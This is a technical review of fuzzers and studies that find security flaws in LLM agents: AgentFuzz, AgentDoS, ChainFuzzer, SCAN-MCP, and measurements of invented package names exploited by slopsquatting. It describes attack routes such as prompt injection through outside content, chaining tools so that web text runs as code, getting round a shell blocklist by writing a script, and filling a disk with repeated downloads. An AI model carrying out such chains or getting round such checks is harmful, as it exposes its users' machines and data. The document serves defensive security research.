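Comparing the tools' precision is also a little unfair to LLMSmith, because its call chains are candidates that someone still has to test, while AgentFuzz's reports are the results of tests. It is fairer to compare how much work remains before a developer has a list of confirmed flaws. AgentFuzz still leaves much less, provided that the application is already running.

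He and colleagues built their test set from published flaws. They took 17 from the work on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz and found 18 more by searching bounty reports and vulnerability databases for terms such as "prompt injection". They ran AgentFuzz using the code released with *Make Agent Defeat Agent*.

AgentFuzz missed five of the 35 flaws and couldn't analyze another 23. Of those 23, 19 are in LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are libraries. A library has no web page that accepts prompts, so someone would first have to build an application around it. Two more are in PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables. PandasAI was one of the 20 applications in AgentFuzz's own evaluation, but the researchers had prepared all of those by hand. He and colleagues report that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith could not automatically build and run a test environment for many cases.

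Four of the five misses are flaws in reading or writing files, which AgentFuzz doesn't look for. That leaves eight flaws of the types it does look for, in software it could run. AgentFuzz found seven of them, TaintP2X found six, and each found what the other missed. Eight cases are far too few to rank the tools, but they suggest that a developer could gain from using both.

AgentFuzz's evaluation therefore measures how well each tool does on applications that are already set up, judged mainly against AgentFuzz's own findings. TaintP2X's evaluation measures how many known flaws each tool finds in a mixed collection of software, and counts a failure to run as a miss. It doesn't count false alarms, which favours static tools over AgentFuzz. In both evaluations, the winning tool came from the team that designed the test, and no independent group has compared the three tools on a test set that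 none of the teams chose.

The second measure matters to someone scanning thousands of repositories, because installing each one would be impractical. A developer with one application already has it running, so most of AgentFuzz's failures in that comparison wouldn't apply. They would still have to add monitoring code, tell AgentFuzz where to send prompts, and use another method for file access.

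### Searching for ways to exhaust memory and disk space

An attacker can also make an application unavailable by causing it to use up its memory or disk space, which is a form of denial of service (DoS). *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Each download stops after 30 seconds, which limits it to about 300 MB, and each chat session has a maximum number of messages. But the agent never deletes the files, so an attacker can fill the disk by opening one session after another and requesting a download in each.

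Every step in this attack is an ordinary request that the agent carries out as intended, so there is no suspicious code for a filter to detect or a model to refuse. An attacker can nearly fill the disk and let an innocent user's request use up the last few megabytes, so that the user appears to have caused the crash.

The team, some of whom also worked on AgentFuzz, built a fuzzer called AgentDoS for these flaws. AgentDoS first uses static analysis to find operations that add data to memory or write it to disk. It then works out when the agent frees the space, because this determines how an attacker could exhaust it:

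- **After each reply.** The attacker has to use everything up with a single prompt.
- **At the end of the session.** The attacker can keep adding data within one long chat.
- **Never.** The attacker can add a little in each of many sessions.

Finally, AgentDoS discards the operations that have a size limit or that outside data doesn't seem to reach. Across 20 open-source agents, this left 2,025 potentially vulnerable operations. The agents free the space after each reply in 77% of cases and at the end of the session in 14%, and never free it in 9%. In a manually checked sample, 95% of these labels were correct. In the five best-known agents, most of the data that stays forever is developer logs, and the rest comes from tools such as file downloaders.

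The search resembles AgentFuzz's. A model writes seeds, using the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) as an extra source of information about its tools. One mutator, the Explorer, rewrites a prompt until it reaches the operation. Another, the Exploiter, then rewrites the prompt to use more memory or disk space. It can include links to very large files that the researchers host. AgentDoS sends successive prompts in the same chat or in new ones, depending on when the agent frees the space. The oracle checks whether the agent stops responding while the operation is running.

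The score for each prompt is

0.5F + 0.5R − N

F combines a rating for meaning, of up to 15, with the same kind of distance term that AgentFuzz uses. R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk space that the prompt used. N is how often the search has chosen the prompt. If the agent frees the space after each reply, R is based on peak use while the prompt runs. Otherwise, R is based on how much space remains in use afterwards.

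F adds at most 8 points, while R adds 10 for a prompt that uses 20% of the memory. AgentDoS also subtracts a full point each time it chooses a prompt, so it moves on from an unproductive prompt much sooner than AgentFuzz does.

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, and Luo and colleagues had received 15 CVE numbers for them by publication. The search took 119 CPU hours. It used an average of 9.32 million tokens per agent, nearly 14 times as many as AgentFuzz, at an estimated cost of $44.30. AgentDoS searched for up to 20 minutes per operation but stopped early if a prompt made no progress for three minutes. It averaged about 3.5 minutes per operation, so it must have stopped early on most of them.

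Without mutation, AgentDoS found only 16 of the 36 flaws, a much larger loss than for AgentFuzz. The initial seeds often failed to reach the operation, and even those that reached it might use very little space. Memory use also guides the search better, because it can rise a little with each change. An oracle that checks whether a marker has reached `eval` returns only yes or no, so a prompt that comes close gets the same result as any other failure.

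Luo and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz on the same agents, after giving it AgentDoS's list of operations and oracle. AgentFuzz found three of the 38 flaws. In 30 cases it reached the operation, but its scoring didn't favor prompts that used more space. In the other five it failed because it starts a new chat for every prompt. The result shows that a search needs a score that fits the failure it is looking for. AgentFuzz wasn't designed for this task, so the result isn't evidence that it is a poor fuzzer.

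The reported recall of 94.7% has the same weakness as AgentFuzz's. The list of 38 flaws contains the 36 that AgentDoS found and two that the researchers found by reading a random sample of 103 operations without a reported flaw. If all such operations have flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 flaws, and its recall is about 48%. The sample contained so few misses that recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. The researchers also excluded two operations as impractical to attack, including one that would take more than 24 hours of continuous requests. An attacker with a script might well wait that long, and counting both would double the estimate of missed flaws.

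Other groups will find these results harder to check than AgentFuzz's. The public files for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) include the 20 applications and the comparison tools, but the team shares AgentDoS only with researchers who pass a review.

The severity of the flaws depends partly on the server's memory and disk space. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware that its developers specify, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the developers specify none. At 300 MB per download, an attacker needs about 34 downloads to fill a 10 GB disk and about 3,300 to fill a 1 TB disk. If the agent never deletes the downloaded files, a larger disk therefore only delays the attack. Extra memory can be a defence if the agent frees memory after each reply, because the attacker then has to exhaust all of it with one prompt.

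Limits in the code are more dependable. AutoGPT, which had seven of the 36 flaws, now restricts each download to 100 MB and each working folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. It is difficult to choose limits that don't block legitimate work, since an agent doing a literature review may have good reason to download hundreds of papers.

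## Searching for failures that need several tools in sequence

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they run a stranger's text as code on the developer's machine. This example comes from *ChainFuzzer*, a March 2026 paper that introduced a fuzzer of the same name.

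The failure can happen even if none of the four tools contains a mistake. The last tool runs script files, as its developer intended. A tester who attacks it directly can choose only the file name, and running a file is harmless unless an earlier tool has saved something harmful in it.

### Direct and indirect links

Two tools are linked directly if one tool's output becomes the other's argument, and indirectly if one tool stores something in a shared place, such as a file or a database, and the other reads it later.

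| Step | What passes between the tools | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Search → download | A web address | Direct |
| Download → save | The downloaded text | Direct |
| Save → run | A file on disk | Indirect |

In the last step, the model passes only the file's name to the run tool, so a check on that tool's argument would not cover any of the downloaded text. The agent could also save the script on Monday and run it in a different conversation on Friday, and Friday's log wouldn't show that the script came from the web.

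Ordinary static analysis struggles with both kinds of link because neither tool's code calls the other. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands but rejects a list of dangerous ones. The second tool checks the command it receives but not the contents of a script that the command runs, so a user can get around the list by writing a forbidden command to a file and then running that file. A reviewer who read either tool's code alone could easily approve it.

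### Working backwards from the dangerous tools

ChainFuzzer first reads the source code of an application's tools to find sink tools, which call a function on a fixed list and have inputs that can affect what they pass to it. A tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. The list covers the same five kinds of operation as AgentFuzz's, and neither list includes reading or writing files.

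ChainFuzzer starts from each sink tool and works backwards to tools that could supply it with data. It assumes a direct link where one tool's output fits another's argument, such as when a search result contains an address and a download tool needs one. It assumes an indirect link where one tool can write to a file or database and another can read or run what is stored there.

These rules produce many chains that no sensible task would need. For example, a tool that summarises documents returns text, and a tool that creates a database index accepts text, but an agent would rarely have a reason to connect them. ChainFuzzer therefore uses GPT-4o to judge whether each chain could serve a realistic task, and drops those that could not.

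The researchers tested 20 open-source applications, each with at least 2,000 GitHub stars, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain. The applications have 998 tools, of which 199 are sink tools. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 chains, or about 12 per sink tool. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that every link was real in 183 (91.5%). They did not estimate how many real chains ChainFuzzer had missed.

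### Repairing the prompt

The application's model chooses which tools to call, so it may not follow a chain that exists in the code. To get it to follow the chain, ChainFuzzer uses GPT-4o to write a request that sets out the steps in order. ChainFuzzer then sends the request and records the application model's reasoning, the tools it called, their arguments and results, and any errors.

GPT-4o then compares the trace with the intended chain to identify what went wrong. The agent may have skipped a step, ignored the result of an earlier one, or stopped to ask for approval. If the agent tried to run a file that didn't exist yet, GPT-4o adds an instruction to save the file first. GPT-4o changes only the part of the request that failed. ChainFuzzer repeats this until the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row or the search reaches its limit.

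This produced stable prompts for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains (93%). In the sample of 200 chains, the original requests led the agent through the whole chain in 27% of runs, and the repaired ones did so in 95%.

Requiring five successes in a row is a fairly weak test. If a prompt works with probability r, it passes with probability r⁵, so a prompt that works 87% of the time passes about half the time. A search that keeps editing and retrying also has several chances to pass by luck. The 95% figure is better evidence of reliability because it comes from running each prompt ten more times.

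It applies to a cooperative user, though. An attacker who is the user can type the repaired prompt, but one who plants a web page depends on what an innocent user requests. The developer looking for a patch probably wouldn't tell the agent which four tools to use and in what order. The 27% isn't a good estimate for ordinary requests either, because even the unrepaired prompts listed the steps.

### What ChainFuzzer reported

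Once a prompt is stable, ChainFuzzer places a test input in the user's message or in outside content, such as a file or a tool's result, and checks what happens at the sink. If both places are plausible, it tries both.

It reported 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) need several tools and 63 need only one. Liu and colleagues reported that AgentFuzz found 34 flaws, also from 20 applications. The table divides the 365 flaws by where the test input entered and gives the oracle for each type of sink.

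| Type of sink | User's message | Outside content | What the oracle requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 82 | 39 | Influenced data reaches the function |
| Code | 53 | 26 | Influenced code reaches the function and has a test effect |
| Web requests | 44 | 53 | The request targets an internal or test address |
| SQL | 29 | 16 | An influenced query has a test effect, which can be an error |
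| Templates | 17 | 6 | A test effect appears in the rendered text |
| Total | 225 | 140 | |

Web requests are the only type for which outside content accounts for more flaws than the user's message. This makes sense, since web pages contain many addresses that an agent may then open.

Shell commands, the largest type, have the weakest oracle. A command counts as soon as influenced data reaches the function, even if nothing harmful happens, so a tool built to run whatever the user types will almost always meet the condition. The SQL oracle is stricter, but an error can mean only that the query was malformed.

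The experiment took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens, or about six million per application. That is only about 510 tokens for each of the applications' 236,000 tool calls. An agent with dozens of tools would normally use more than that just to read their descriptions, so the total may leave out the applications' own use of GPT-5.1.

### What each part contributed

The researchers also ran ChainFuzzer with one part missing at a time.

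| Version | Flaws found | Types of sink covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 365 | 5 |
| No variation of test inputs | 132 | 5 |
| No prompt repair | 96 | 4 |
| No chain extraction | 63 | 3 |

Removing chain extraction caused the largest drop, but this was almost inevitable because a version that doesn't look for chains can find only the 63 single-tool flaws. The version without prompt repair is more informative because it had the same chains and still failed to confirm 269 flaws.

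In a separate test on 100 flaws, five varied test inputs triggered the failure in 88.6% of trials, compared with 18.2% for a single repeated input. The researchers chose these flaws from those that the complete tool had already confirmed with the help of variation, so the comparison favours variation, and 88.6% is probably too high for undiscovered flaws. Still, the gap is wide enough that variation very likely helps.

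The ablation suggests that repetition does badly because a given input tends either to work repeatedly or not to work at all. If each repeat independently had an 18.2% chance of success, five repeats would trigger a flaw about 63% of the time. Without variation, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 132 of the 365 flaws, or 36%, though the two experiments may have allowed different numbers of attempts.

### Why there are more flaws than sink tools

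ChainFuzzer found 365 "unique" flaws at the end of chains that lead to only 199 sink tools. The paper never defines "unique". The count may treat different routes to the same tool as separate flaws, or count a route twice if both the user's message and outside content can trigger the failure. It can't be one flaw per sink tool, because the maximum would then be 199. It probably isn't one per stable chain either, because then five out of six of the 2,213 stable chains would have had to fail the final test.

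If three different chains end at the same run tool, an attacker has three routes and a developer has three sets of logs to understand. But the developer can close all three routes by changing the run tool to accept only a few approved scripts. For planning repairs, the three chains therefore count as one flaw, and a total counted this way could be much smaller than 365.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed individual tools on 273 MCP servers and found 508 candidate flaws. Manual review removed 103 that were not flaws and 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 343 tools. There are fewer flaws than tools because one mistake in shared code can affect several tools. If ChainFuzzer's total shrank in the same proportion, about 180 flaws would remain. This is only an illustration, since ChainFuzzer may already have merged some duplicates.

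It is also unclear how many of the 302 flaws need several tools. By definition, a sink tool passes its own input to a dangerous function, so an attacker who can make the agent call that tool directly may not need the earlier steps. The ablation doesn't resolve this, because the same sink tool could account for one of the 63 single-tool flaws and several of the 302. Repeating each successful attack with only the last tool would be a better check, but the paper reports no such control.

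### When running code is the product's purpose

A developer who asks an agent on her own laptop to run a script gains no access she didn't already have. If a stranger sends the same request to a company's public chatbot and the script runs on the company's main server, the stranger gains access the company never meant to give. In the patch example, the stranger who wrote the web page gains access to the developer's laptop. ChainFuzzer's oracle can give the same result in all three cases because it checks what reached the function, not what the sender already had permission to do.

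For flaws that enter through the user's message, the researchers assume a malicious user and a remote agent. This is reasonable for a public service, but some of the 20 applications aren't meant to be public services. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each installation is for one person or a group who trust each other. By default, the assistant can run commands without asking for approval, which the document calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Similarly, the *Security* page for Langflow, a visual editor for building LLM applications, describes it as a code execution platform and makes whoever deploys it responsible for isolating users from each other.

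The developers of these two applications would presumably reject some of the 225 user-message flaws. The paper doesn't break the total down by application, so they might reject only a handful or a large share.

The 140 flaws that enter through outside content are more clearly harmful, since the user never agreed to run a stranger's code. Even so, some projects don't accept responsibility for them. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment). Under its disclosure policy, LangChain accepts prompt injection only as a way of exploiting a real flaw in a framework's code, because it reasons that the framework can't stop a model from being manipulated and the application's developer has to limit the damage. In its security guide, LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use any access it has. For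 example, if the model's database credentials allow deletion, they should expect it to delete data at some point.

Similar reports can be judged differently. Huntr's listing of LangChain reports from 2024 marks one about prompt injection leading to code execution as "informative", and one about unrestricted requests from a request tool as "not applicable". But a report that LangChain's web research component allowed server-side request forgery received a CVE number and $125. This may be because developers expect a general request tool to open any address, while a research component has no obvious need to reach internal services.

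Ananto and colleagues decide whether a tool has a flaw by comparing its behavior with its description. A tool described as staying inside one folder has a flaw if it opens files elsewhere, but a tool meant to run AppleScript (a Mac scripting language) is not flawed just because it runs AppleScript. This test works well for single tools. In the patch example, however, every tool behaves as described, and no description covers what the tools do together. The researchers leave sequences of tool calls to future work.

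Software can be unsafe to deploy even when its developers don't classify a reported problem as a vulnerability. Zha and colleagues reported a sequence of tool calls in a widely used browser automation server that leads an agent to open an attacker's page, click its upload button and upload a private file. The vendor first classified the report as out of scope, but changed how the server handles upload paths about two weeks later.

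*ChainFuzzer* proposes, among other remedies, recording which tool produced each file and whether its content came from outside. This fits these disputed cases well, because the run tool could then refuse scripts from the web and still run the user's own. But it would also block the patch that the developer wanted, so the application would still need a way for her to inspect and approve the script.

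### Checks by other researchers

The paper reports no confirmations from developers and no CVE numbers, and it has a placeholder where the link to the code should be. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The total of 365 therefore depends on the team's own oracles and counting method.

The best independent evidence that such chains exist comes from a November 2026 study by Zha and colleagues. Their program, SCAN-MCP, uses a model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second. It then joins the linked pairs into chains of up to four tools. A server with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so ten tools give 90 pairs and 50 tools give 2,450.

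SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of them (31%) describe chains. Most are unconfirmed, and the number of distinct flaws behind them is unknown. The researchers tried to reproduce every report from a random sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 19 of the 20 chains and 105 of the 130 single-tool reports.

They also ran the control missing from ChainFuzzer. They used only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains, starting from the same state and with the same permissions. None of the 19 effects occurred. This is good evidence that those chains need their earlier steps, although the 19 come from only nine servers.

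In SCAN-MCP's test, the researchers called the tools themselves instead of having a model call them. The study shows more convincingly than ChainFuzzer that a combination of tools can be dangerous, but ChainFuzzer includes a model and shows that it can be led to call tools in such combinations.

Neither study gives a dependable figure for the share of flaws that need several tools. The share is 83% in ChainFuzzer's count, 31% in SCAN-MCP's reports, and 15% among the flaws that Zha and colleagues confirmed by hand. Server size may explain part of the difference between the last two figures, because servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of all reports of multi-tool flaws but none of those in the hand-checked sample.

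Earlier work on a different attack supports the general concern about combinations of tools. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that hijack an agent's sequence of tools to collect or falsify information. Their scanner found that 75% of 66 tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex were vulnerable.

A model with access to a dangerous combination of tools will not necessarily use it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. It examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the pairs, but people who reviewed a sample of the warnings judged only about 18% of that sample to be real risks.

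The researchers then asked models directly to download and run a program, which is close to the end of the patch example. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused altogether. In a control that varied only the installed skills, the models complied most often when there were none, in 17 of 18 trials. The combination of skills affected what the agent could do, but whether the agent did it depended largely on the model. ChainFuzzer tested every application with GPT-5.1, so its results could differ considerably with another model.

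Results from one set of applications may not carry over to another. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports an independent run of AgentFuzz on four newer agents, which lasted 57 hours and confirmed none of 20 known flaws. AgentFuzz was at a disadvantage because it sends only prompts, and many of those flaws were much easier to trigger through an installed skill. ChainFuzzer can also place test inputs in outside content, but nobody has published a comparable test of it.

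## Sampling models for names that do not exist

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer need the source code of the application they test. Searching for names that don't exist requires only the model behind an application, or a similar one. The searcher asks the model many ordinary questions, checks which names in the answers don't exist, and records the ones that keep appearing.

An invented name is the name of a package, repository or web address that a model presents as real but that does not exist. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant how to read invoices in an unusual format, and the assistant recommends a package that nobody has published. The developer's installer looks for the package in a registry, a public site that hosts packages, and finds nothing. But if an attacker has published a package under that name, the installer downloads it and can run the attacker's code during installation.

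This is a chained failure without prompt injection. The developer's question is harmless, the attacker never sends the model anything, and the installer works as intended. The searcher's oracle is about as simple as the one for the calculator, since it only has to check whether the package is in the registry.

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering package names that models invent in order to catch other people's installations, and it takes few resources. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) points out that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, the main Python registry, or npm, the JavaScript one, and that neither reviews first uploads. Collecting about 200,000 model answers for that study cost roughly $1,160.

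The search can also use feedback. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a fuzzer that looks for invented Python packages. HFuzzer found more distinct names than an adapted version of an earlier fuzzer. Finding more names is useful for measuring a model, but an attacker has more reason to want a short list of names the model invents often than a long list.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

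Most studies report an overall rate, such as the share of nonexistent names among the packages in a model's answers. An attacker cares more about how often the model repeats a particular nonexistent name.

If N people ask similar questions and a share q of the answers contain a certain invented name, about Nq people will see it. An attacker who registers k names can therefore reach at most N times the sum of the k largest values of q. The overall rate of invented names also includes names that appear only once.

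A model that invents a package in 20% of its answers but never repeats a name can expose fewer people to an attack than a model that does so in only 1% of answers but always uses the same name. Over 100,000 answers, an attacker who has registered one name from each model would reach at most one person through the first model and about 1,000 through the second.

The names worth registering are also the easiest to find, because models produce them often. By the repeated-trials formula, 300 answers have about a 95% chance of including a particular name with a q of 1%. An attacker also benefits when several models produce the same name, because the attacker usually doesn't know which assistant a developer uses.

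### The first large measurement

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of prompts. One set came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The other came from descriptions of popular packages, which a model turned into coding tasks.

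The name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package, which makes it hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs. The researchers therefore looked for install commands in the model's answers, asked the model which packages its code required, and separately asked it which packages the task required. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

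The 576,000 code samples produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, each of which appeared about twice on average.

Most of the prompts behind that average fell at one extreme or the other. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Choosing prompts this way favours names that come up often. An attacker's sample has the same bias, so the 43% is a reasonable guide to what an attacker would find, though not to everything a model might invent.

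Repetition across models was much rarer, as 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family mostly invented different names. An attacker or defender in 2024 would therefore have had to sample each popular model separately.

Few of the invented Python names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six changes away. Protections against typosquatting, the older trick of registering a misspelled version of a popular name, would therefore miss most of them. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages.

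Spracklen and colleagues didn't register any of the names to see who would install them, because they thought doing so would mislead users and undermine the registry. They share the full list only with researchers whose identities they have checked.

### Five newer models

Churilov repeated the experiment with the same prompts in April 2026, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The results first appeared in May, and a fourth version replaced all the figures in November. In the latest version, the five models gave 199,840 answers and invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, did about as well as the others.

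The ranking depends on whether the study counts package names or answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers with an invented name (2.15%). It declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 104 came from all five models (88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript). These shared names are only 4.6% of the total, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the other names. An attacker could therefore target only the shared names and still reach a large share of the developers who receive an invented one.

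Outsiders can't register some of the 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm that an organisation already controls, so nobody else can publish there. PyPI also refuses some names. Its security team found that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on the earlier, longer list of shared names, but hasn't published a figure for the current list.

### What the live checks changed

The earlier versions reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, about a quarter higher, and 127 shared names. They compared each name with a saved list of packages from 2025, so any package published between the date of the list and the experiment counted as invented.

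For the fourth version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries, using two methods per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if every lookup agreed. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the publication date with the time of the model's answer, because a name registered after the experiment would otherwise seem to have existed all along.

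Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098, for these reasons:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Status unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

The outdated list caused only about a sixth of the errors, and most came from flagging correct code. For example, a program that uses the image library `opencv-python` must import it as `cv2`, and a check that looks for a package named `cv2` can wrongly count the name as made up. The new version uses a table of about 1,157 common import names to avoid this, but rarer names may still inflate the rate a little.

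Similar mistakes could affect other studies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python and found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7%. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names at about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The two studies used the same prompts but collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked each model to list the packages it needed, while Churilov took names from the install commands and import statements in the answer. A model might invent more names when asked for a list than when writing code. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence that nothing has improved, and a fair comparison would need to use one method on both generations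 of models.

The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may also have seen them in training, which could lower their rates. The study misses packages in requirements files and in the commands of several other installers.

### Why some studies find almost none and others almost all

In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (June 2026), Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui gave six models 189 realistic programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark. None of the 1,134 answers imported a package that didn't exist, once the researchers had allowed for import names.

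Better models can't explain this result. One of the six was the old CodeLlama 7B, whose rate of invented names was about 26% in Spracklen and colleagues' study. Another was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented a name in 5.1% of its Python answers in Churilov's study. At that rate, it should have invented a name in about ten of the 189 tasks.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. BigCodeBench problems mostly call for well-known libraries, while half of Spracklen and colleagues' prompts come from the descriptions of thousands of packages, many of them obscure. Churilov also found higher rates of invented names on those prompts than on the Stack Overflow questions, for every model. Developers who work in specialised fields may therefore see invented names more often than those who stick to popular libraries.

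Hillah and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts that asked for niche or made-up libraries by name. This time, 244 of the 600 answers (41%) imported a package that didn't exist.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, some of which named a package that had never existed. The models went along with the request in 94% of cases for npm packages, 87% for Rust packages and 63% for Python ones. Size helped little, since even the largest models went along in 85% of cases for npm and Rust. However, the npm figure comes from only 12 prompts, and an answer counted as a failure even if the model warned, before writing the code, that the package might not exist.

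| Study | What the prompts ask for | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillah and colleagues | Realistic tasks | Answers | 0% |
| Churilov | Stack Overflow questions and tasks based on packages | Package mentions | 3.6–5.0% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | The same | Package mentions | 5.2% (commercial), 21.7% (open) |
| Hillah and colleagues | Niche or made-up libraries, by name | Answers | 41% |
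| Dasu and colleagues | Nonexistent npm packages, by name | Answers | 94% |

The studies with the highest rates put the false name in the prompt and measure how often the model accepts it. Their rates don't show which names an attacker should expect a model to invent in response to ordinary questions. They do suggest that a model will probably use a false name it reads in a tutorial, a colleague's message or an agent's instructions.

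The wording of a request also affects how often models fail. In *Refusing the Impossible*, requests that sounded like routine work for internal documentation led to failures 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. This is a concern for agents, whose instructions usually read like routine work. Misspelled versions of real names caused failures in only 14% of cases, so the models seem to detect a name that looks wrong much more readily than one that looks right but doesn't exist.

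Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found the same pattern within a single set of 300 prompts. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, their checker still flagged a package after a retry on up to 10% of routine prompts and on 40% to 73% of prompts meant to make the model invent something.

### Repositories that are newer than the model

The address of a GitHub repository contains the owner's name and the repository's name. People tend to remember only the repository's name, so a coding assistant that has to download the repository must supply the owner's name itself. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten popular repositories from 2025, and in 0.9% for five well-known ones from 2013 to 2018.

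Most of this gap probably comes from the models' training data. A model can't have learned the owner of a project that started after its training ended, and the few recent repositories that models got right were older than the models' training cutoff. The 92.4% therefore applies to new projects that suddenly become popular, which are also the ones many people want to download.

When a model names the wrong owner for a repository, an attacker can exploit the mistake if that name is free to register. This was true of 27% of the answers for recent repositories. Many of the other answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, or a placeholder such as "username".

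In tests, the coding assistant Cursor CLI gave the project's correct address in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched the web first, and a wrong address in 99.1% of those in which it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. The researchers didn't assign searches at random, so differences between models and prompts could explain part of the gap. But a model without the address can only guess, so searching probably explains most of it.

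### Names that researchers registered first

Sampling shows which nonexistent names a model writes, but the only way to find out whether anyone acts on one is to register it. The best-known examples come from researchers who registered a name before an attacker could.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that they repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli`, a Python package that didn't exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Aikido adds that Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. A person could easily guess the name too, so the total doesn't show how many downloads began with a model's answer.

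In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido claimed the unregistered npm package name `react-codeshift`, which appeared in instructions for people or agents to run in 237 GitHub repositories. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced all of these instructions to a single October 2025 commit that added 47 agent skills, which a model had written and apparently nobody had checked. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

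This name spread by copying. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the first, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, so the 237 repositories are evidence of only one invention. A name that a model produces only once can still become common if people or agents reuse the text. Sampling the model would not reveal this, so the searcher also has to look through public code and documentation.

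Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from automatic scanners on the first day and then none. Eriksen takes the later downloads as proof that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but people or late scanners could also have caused a dozen downloads. Nobody was harmed, and the package is now a safe placeholder.

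People also refer to nonexistent packages without help from a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recounts starting this research after following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, which said to run a package that nobody had published. A false name in a repository therefore doesn't prove that a model invented it.

### What strangers have registered

Churilov's study provides better evidence of how often other people register invented names, partly because its list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. Churilov sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, in April 2026, but it went into a public repository a day later.

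If attackers had been looking for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, and two of the 101 unpublished ones were. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It could reliably detect only an increase from a 1% registration rate to about 10.5% or more. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen it.

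Overall, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, or 1.1%. Half of the unpublished names among them were taken within 89 days. The 25 registrations break down as follows:

- One package carried malware, and npm removed it.
- One was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation.
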